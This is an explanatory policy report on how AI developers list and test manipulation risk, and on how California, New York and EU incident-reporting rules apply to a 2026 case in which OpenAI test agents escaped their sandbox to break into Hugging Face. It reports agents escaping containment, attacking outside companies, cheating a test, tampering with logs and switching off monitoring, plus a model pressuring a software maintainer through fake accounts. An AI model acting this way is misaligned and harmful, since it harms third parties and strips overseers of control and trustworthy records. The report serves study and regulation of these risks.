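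OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings at the same time, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Removing the category therefore probably didn't cancel any safeguards, but OpenAI did give up a routine measurement and a commitment to act if a later model scored higher.

The APA never explained why it dropped its diagnosis for extreme stress from the DSM, but OpenAI did give reasons for dropping persuasion. Under the new framework, a tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

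- There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criteria they failed, and several are possible. Governments and political groups were already running large propaganda campaigns in 2021. A campaign usually takes time, so others can respond to it. Damage to an election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. Persuasion is also hard to measure, because an argument that convinces one person may annoy another.

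But someone could reasonably have argued for keeping persuasion under the same criteria. A chatbot could hold personal conversations with millions of people far more cheaply than human propagandists could, which might count as new, and an election is hard to rerun.

It is harder to see why OpenAI didn't make persuasion a research category, since those categories don't have to meet these criteria. In the same update, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into the research categories, even though it said nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can use ordinary volunteers.

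OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its Model Spec, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It also argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state laws on recording where AI-generated content comes from. Such records could help people recognise a fake photograph, but would do little for someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk.

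### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets the critical level for manipulation at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where the change is reasonably likely to add harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new category put the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice.

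That research distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. A chatbot that gets around someone's reasoning by playing on their fears causes process harm, whatever the person then decides. Outcome harms include lost money, injury and damage to democracy. The company's category covers only severe outcomes, so it excludes much of what people would ordinarily call manipulation.

Google DeepMind agreed with much of OpenAI's reasoning but decided to start testing for manipulation, which OpenAI decided didn't belong on its list. DeepMind described research on severe manipulation as "nascent" and its own threshold as "exploratory". It also recommended only modest security for a model that crossed the threshold, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

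The disagreement is partly about whether to list a harm before anyone knows how to define its threshold, as in the dispute over gaming disorder. The case for listing early seems stronger for AI manipulation, because a provisional test category mainly requires the company to do some research, while a provisional diagnosis can stigmatise a healthy person. A poor test might create false confidence, but having no test is hardly more informative.

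Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, kept the definition and still called it exploratory. It raised the recommended security for all three misuse categories, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced lower thresholds for less extreme risks from CBRN weapons and from models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation.

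### Back on OpenAI's list for legal reasons

The EU Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements, including the Code and a California law on advanced AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation, which it defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and illustrates with influence operations and election interference.

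Other companies had added the risk to their documents by then. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes it among its capability thresholds, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside CBRN and cybersecurity.

| Date | Document | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Tracked category |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version | Removed |
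| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Specified systemic risk |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework | Added, with an exploratory threshold |
| February 2026 | Microsoft's framework | Included among capability thresholds |
| April 2026 | xAI's system card | Assessed for a new model |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's legal framework | Listed, without a threshold |

The EU Code seems to have led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list, since OpenAI named the Code as one of the requirements it was meeting. The Code's influence on Google DeepMind is less clear. Google DeepMind published its manipulation category two months after the Code was finished, but explained it by citing its own research.

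OpenAI's legal framework also has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That makes manipulation easier to include, although the effects of a long campaign may not count as one incident.

The new entry defines manipulation but sets no test that a model could fail. OpenAI described three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but gave manipulation only a short paragraph that calls its approach "exploratory". It also estimated how likely and how severe the other risks are, but was "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation.

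OpenAI argued that monitoring after release may be better suited to addressing manipulation than testing before release. The argument has some merit, because a single political message can look harmless until an investigator finds a thousand accounts posting versions of it, which no test of one conversation would reveal. But a company that relies only on monitoring can't learn before release that its new model is much more persuasive than the last one. Monitoring also works only if the company notices the misuse.

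### Testing manipulation on people

Google DeepMind published its first results under the new category in November 2025, for Gemini 3 Pro. The company recruited 610 British participants online and asked for their views on a topic. Then 421 of them talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone for their views again, and measured behaviour by whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

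On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed people's views or behaviour more than the flashcards did. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and Google DeepMind reported that neither came near the alert threshold. In simulated conversations, however, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help the user reach a decision.

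Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) objected in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the study had too few participants to detect a real difference between the models. On one measure, the odds that a participant switched sides more than doubled, but the estimate was so uncertain that the increase was not statistically significant.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose *n* people talk to each model, and shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them switch sides. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about

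1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

If 3 per cent of people switched after the older model and 6 per cent after the newer, with 210 people per model, the difference would be 3 percentage points and the margin of error about 4. The researchers couldn't rule out chance, even though the newer model would have changed twice as many minds. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive. They may be right, but with a margin this wide the data are weak evidence either way.

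The next results came in February 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of a change were up to 3.6 times as high as in the comparison group without AI. If 20 per cent of the comparison group changed their beliefs, the odds would rise from 0.25 without AI to 0.9 with it, which is about 47 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the comparison group changed, the figure with AI would be about 16 per cent. The model card gives neither the underlying percentages nor the alert threshold, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or how close the model came to triggering a response.

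The company has also run a much larger set of nine studies, with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the paper on this research, covers public policy, finance and health. Participants made simulated investments in the finance studies and chose between dietary supplements in the health studies.

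The chatbots were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another, which makes any single manipulation score unreliable. A company that tested only health topics might miss a model that was good at misleading investors.

Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion in these experiments. King describes persuasion with facts and evidence as beneficial, and manipulation as exploiting people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses. But a participant who changes their mind after a conversation may just have heard a good argument. The researchers counted manipulative techniques in the transcripts and found signs that some were more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, though King says this needs more research.

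### Which models agreed to persuade

A model can be persuasive and still refuse to help someone who wants to do harm. To measure models' willingness to persuade, Kowal and colleagues instructed them to argue for positions ranging from harmless opinions to terrorist recruitment, and counted how often the models tried. For ethical reasons, they did not test whether the most dangerous arguments worked on people.

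In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied 35 per cent of the time. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its list and Google DeepMind had added it, so the results are the opposite of what we would expect if listing a risk led companies to mitigate it.

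The size of the difference depended on the settings. When Gemini 3 Pro spent more effort reasoning before it answered, its rate fell from about 90 to 25 per cent. When the researchers removed two sentences that described the task as a study and urged the model to persuade at all costs, the rate was 75 per cent. Both rates were still far above its competitors'. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, however, refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control over AI.

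Google DeepMind's own report is more favourable. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. Both findings may be right. Kowal and colleagues note that leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but that many comply when asked to persuade somebody else to commit it. A large test made up mostly of other kinds of request could miss this.

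### Tests followed the list, but refusals didn't

Having a category for manipulation seems to have affected whether companies measured it. Google DeepMind published manipulation results for two models within five months of adding the category, while OpenAI was still at an early stage of developing an assessment more than a year after it dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind's manipulation research began before it added the category, so the same interest probably led to both the research and the category, but the category gave the company a reason to repeat the tests for each major model.

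OpenAI may also have been measuring more than its lists show. When it removed persuasion, it said it would continue to study its models' persuasive and relational abilities. Its later tests of emotional reliance, introduced after the sycophancy episode, cover one way a chatbot can gain influence over a user, but they do not replace tests of whether someone could use the model to mislead voters.

There is much less evidence that the category led to mitigation. One reason is that Google DeepMind's models stayed below its thresholds, so the category never required new safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that a representative, asked how the company was limiting the danger, said it was tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations. King also notes that the company separately tests safeguards on dangerous topics such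 as terrorism. The new category therefore mostly did not measure Gemini 3 Pro's willingness to argue for violence.

The companies might also have ranked differently in a test a few months earlier or later, because Kowal and colleagues found that the rate of harmful persuasion rose and fell sharply between Gemini releases, with no overall trend. The companies train their models differently too, and any of those differences could explain the refusals. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its human experiments, so an outside team could run the same study on several companies' models. That would at least show whether OpenAI's models are more or less persuasive than Google's.

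The category will face a stronger test if a Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind would then have to assess the risk and plan a response. It could add safeguards, but its framework also lets it change the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Outsiders may have little say in that decision. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company has not specified when it would consult external experts or who inside the company could block a release.

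## AI agents out of control: what the law counts as an incident

Google DeepMind and OpenAI decide for themselves when a model has crossed a threshold, but some laws now require AI developers to report certain incidents to the government. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI models that use software tools and work through a task in many steps, when the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California had an incident-reporting law in force at the time, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

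### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and only 38 of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mention misalignment, so the reporting duties come from the states. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count:

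- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The fourth kind also requires that the deception happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and that it show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

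The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

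This wording is from New York State Senate Bill *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act in 2026. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

Legislators in California and New York had considered wider definitions. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a late amendment to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. New York's legislature passed a wide definition in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "safety incident" to include a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An incident did not have to cause harm, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of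 an increased risk of critical harm".

The governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the amended act uses California's four categories instead. It keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the act imposed no duty in July 2026.

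### Serious incidents in Europe

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

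Developers whose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. Under the Code, cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights outside the company.

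The European definition sets no dollar threshold, doesn't exempt tests, and doesn't depend on whether the model deceived anyone. But every outcome except the breach of rights must be "serious", which leaves developers and officials much room to disagree about what qualifies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

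OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure how good the models were at hacking. It had confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated environment with no route to the open internet. The models escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to do either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that, by OpenAI's account, they made the attack because they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

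OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating and tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt's summary. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, which differs somewhat from OpenAI's first account.

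At a legislative hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's John Lindsay blamed an unusual combination of conditions: the agents' improvised way of passing information, an unusually persistent model, and tests run with reduced safeguards. He said OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The agents had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report listed in the AI Incident Database.

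Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company responded. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

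### Did the break-in count?

The table compares California's definition with New York's discarded one and the European one.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's 2025 wording | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone be hurt? | Yes, for stolen weights or loss of control | No | No |
| Are tests exempt? | Only tests designed to bring out the deception | No | No |
| Must the model deceive its developer? | Yes, if it has done no harm | No | No |
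| Is there a damage threshold? | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, for catastrophic harm | No, but the incident must be evidence of increased risk | Harm must be "serious" |
| Did the break-in count? | Officials said no, but it is arguable | Probably | Arguably |

The first three Californian categories don't apply. Nobody reported an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

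The fourth category is harder because a developer has to answer several questions at once. One is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, the investigators reported the attempts to tamper with logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

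The incident probably isn't exempt just because it happened during a test. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion the same way, though KQED described it as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

They considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. They argued that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than one that kills 50 people, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. The law also requires only that the incident *demonstrate* a higher risk, so catastrophic damage need not have happened. Hundreds of agents working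 together to attack a company without human direction seem like fairly good evidence that a much worse attack is possible. Given what is now known about the logs, OpenAI would have had a reasonable basis for reporting the break-in under SB 53, though a court might well disagree.

Cal OES disagreed. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" and that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, confused loss of control with catastrophic risk when she described it as requiring a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A single injury is enough for the loss-of-control category.

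According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, but did not specify which ones or cite a legal duty. California's definition, like the Johannesburg definition of silicosis, kept a real case out of the official record because the case lacked one required feature.

The argument for reporting is stronger under the European rules. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks, and if the agents reached personal data, the breach might also have infringed data protection rights. It is unclear whether the harm was serious enough to require a report. OpenAI also faced less risk if it judged this wrongly, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

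A second case from the same month is further outside the definitions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted, which rules out the first three Californian categories and probably the European definition too. California's fourth category covers only deception of the developer, and Claude was trying to deceive a stranger. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but deceiving outsiders does not by itself count as a critical safety incident under California's law.

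### What companies did without a duty to report

Perhaps the most useful response to OpenAI's disclosure came from its competitor Anthropic, which searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests for similar incidents and found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that a contractor had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet, and that the organisations' names resembled those of the fictional targets. Anthropic stopped the tests, notified the organisations and published its findings. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have applied to it regardless of how much damage it did. Meta later disclosed incidents as well.

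OpenAI stopped the tests involved in the attack and redesigned their test environment. In August it also announced that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. That threshold falls under one of the categories OpenAI tracks voluntarily, so the company's own list led to a pause within weeks of the break-in. No report had been made under the state's mandatory list by then.

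METR and Redwood Research found in a later test that an agent could avoid the monitoring OpenAI had in July in several ways, and that this monitoring did not at first cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

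In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This resembles SB 53's fourth category more closely than the Hugging Face break-in does, because the agents were doing the company's ordinary work rather than taking a test. But someone would still have to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

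### California sues

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The main allegations, as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), are that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed, ignored signs that agents were escaping, and misled the public about its safeguards.

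The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the official count of critical safety incidents is a poor measure of how often developers lose control of their models.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Courts can count violations in different ways, but if one counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, and the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI.

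OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The lawsuit shows that a state can act on a harm its reporting law does not cover, much as OSHA can use its general duty clause. But the suit began four months after the attack, and Bonta had to subpoena information that a reporting duty might have provided routinely. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

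### The case for a narrow definition

Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to collect a report on every security breach at an AI company. Developers can face large penalties for failing to report, so they need to know in advance what counts as an incident. A wide definition could also give officials more reports than they can read. Before the break-in, METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Suppose 1 per cent of the 141,000 test runs Anthropic searched had included minor cheating, and the law covered any behaviour nobody had requested. Anthropic would have filed about 1,410 reports, and officials would have had to find the three break-ins among them.

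Wider duties can also favour large companies. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said such requirements could become a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection applies more strongly to continuous monitoring, which OpenAI says is expensive, than to a duty to report. According to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, a report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

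SB 53 is narrow without being clear, though there is a good argument for clear duties. To apply its fourth category, a developer must decide what an AI agent was trying to hide and how much the chance of a catastrophe has changed. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know either until after an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt.

A wider rule could be easier to apply. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three cases without covering ordinary cheating on a test. It might miss the attack that happened under the British institute's supervision if the malicious code never ran. Legislators would therefore have to decide whether to include attempts.

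### The case for reporting near misses

Supporters of a wider definition think the most useful incidents are often near misses, in which something went badly wrong but luck or quick action prevented serious harm. If a model kills dozens of people or does $1 billion of damage, the government will hear about it anyway. A near miss can reveal the same weakness while there is still time to fix it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

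The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic found its three break-ins only because another company had published an account of a similar failure. Other developers may have had incidents they never looked for, and KQED points out that a company's silence does not mean it has had no incidents. A voluntary system also puts companies that disclose failures under more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

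Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much the government or the public could learn from an incident. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety measures. They would require little paperwork for this broad category and more demanding disclosures for the narrow ones. They would also let regulators revise the list, because a type of incident becomes less informative once everyone understands it.

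State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the break-in would have fallen under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have been more useful than another report. METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of serious misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs encouraged it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take months, so it would be practical for only a few of the incidents that a wide definition covers.

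A duty to report near misses could discourage companies from looking for them. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that a company can't avoid finding near misses by testing less, and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. This might reduce the problem, but a regulator would still depend heavily on developers' own monitoring, and OpenAI's agents had been able to disable some of the company's monitoring.

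Reports are also useful only if someone can act on them. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's new office will receive similar summaries, and from 2028 it must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. According to both Snow and Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed warning signs before July. A duty to report them would have helped Hugging Face only if officials had quickly understood the report and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests.
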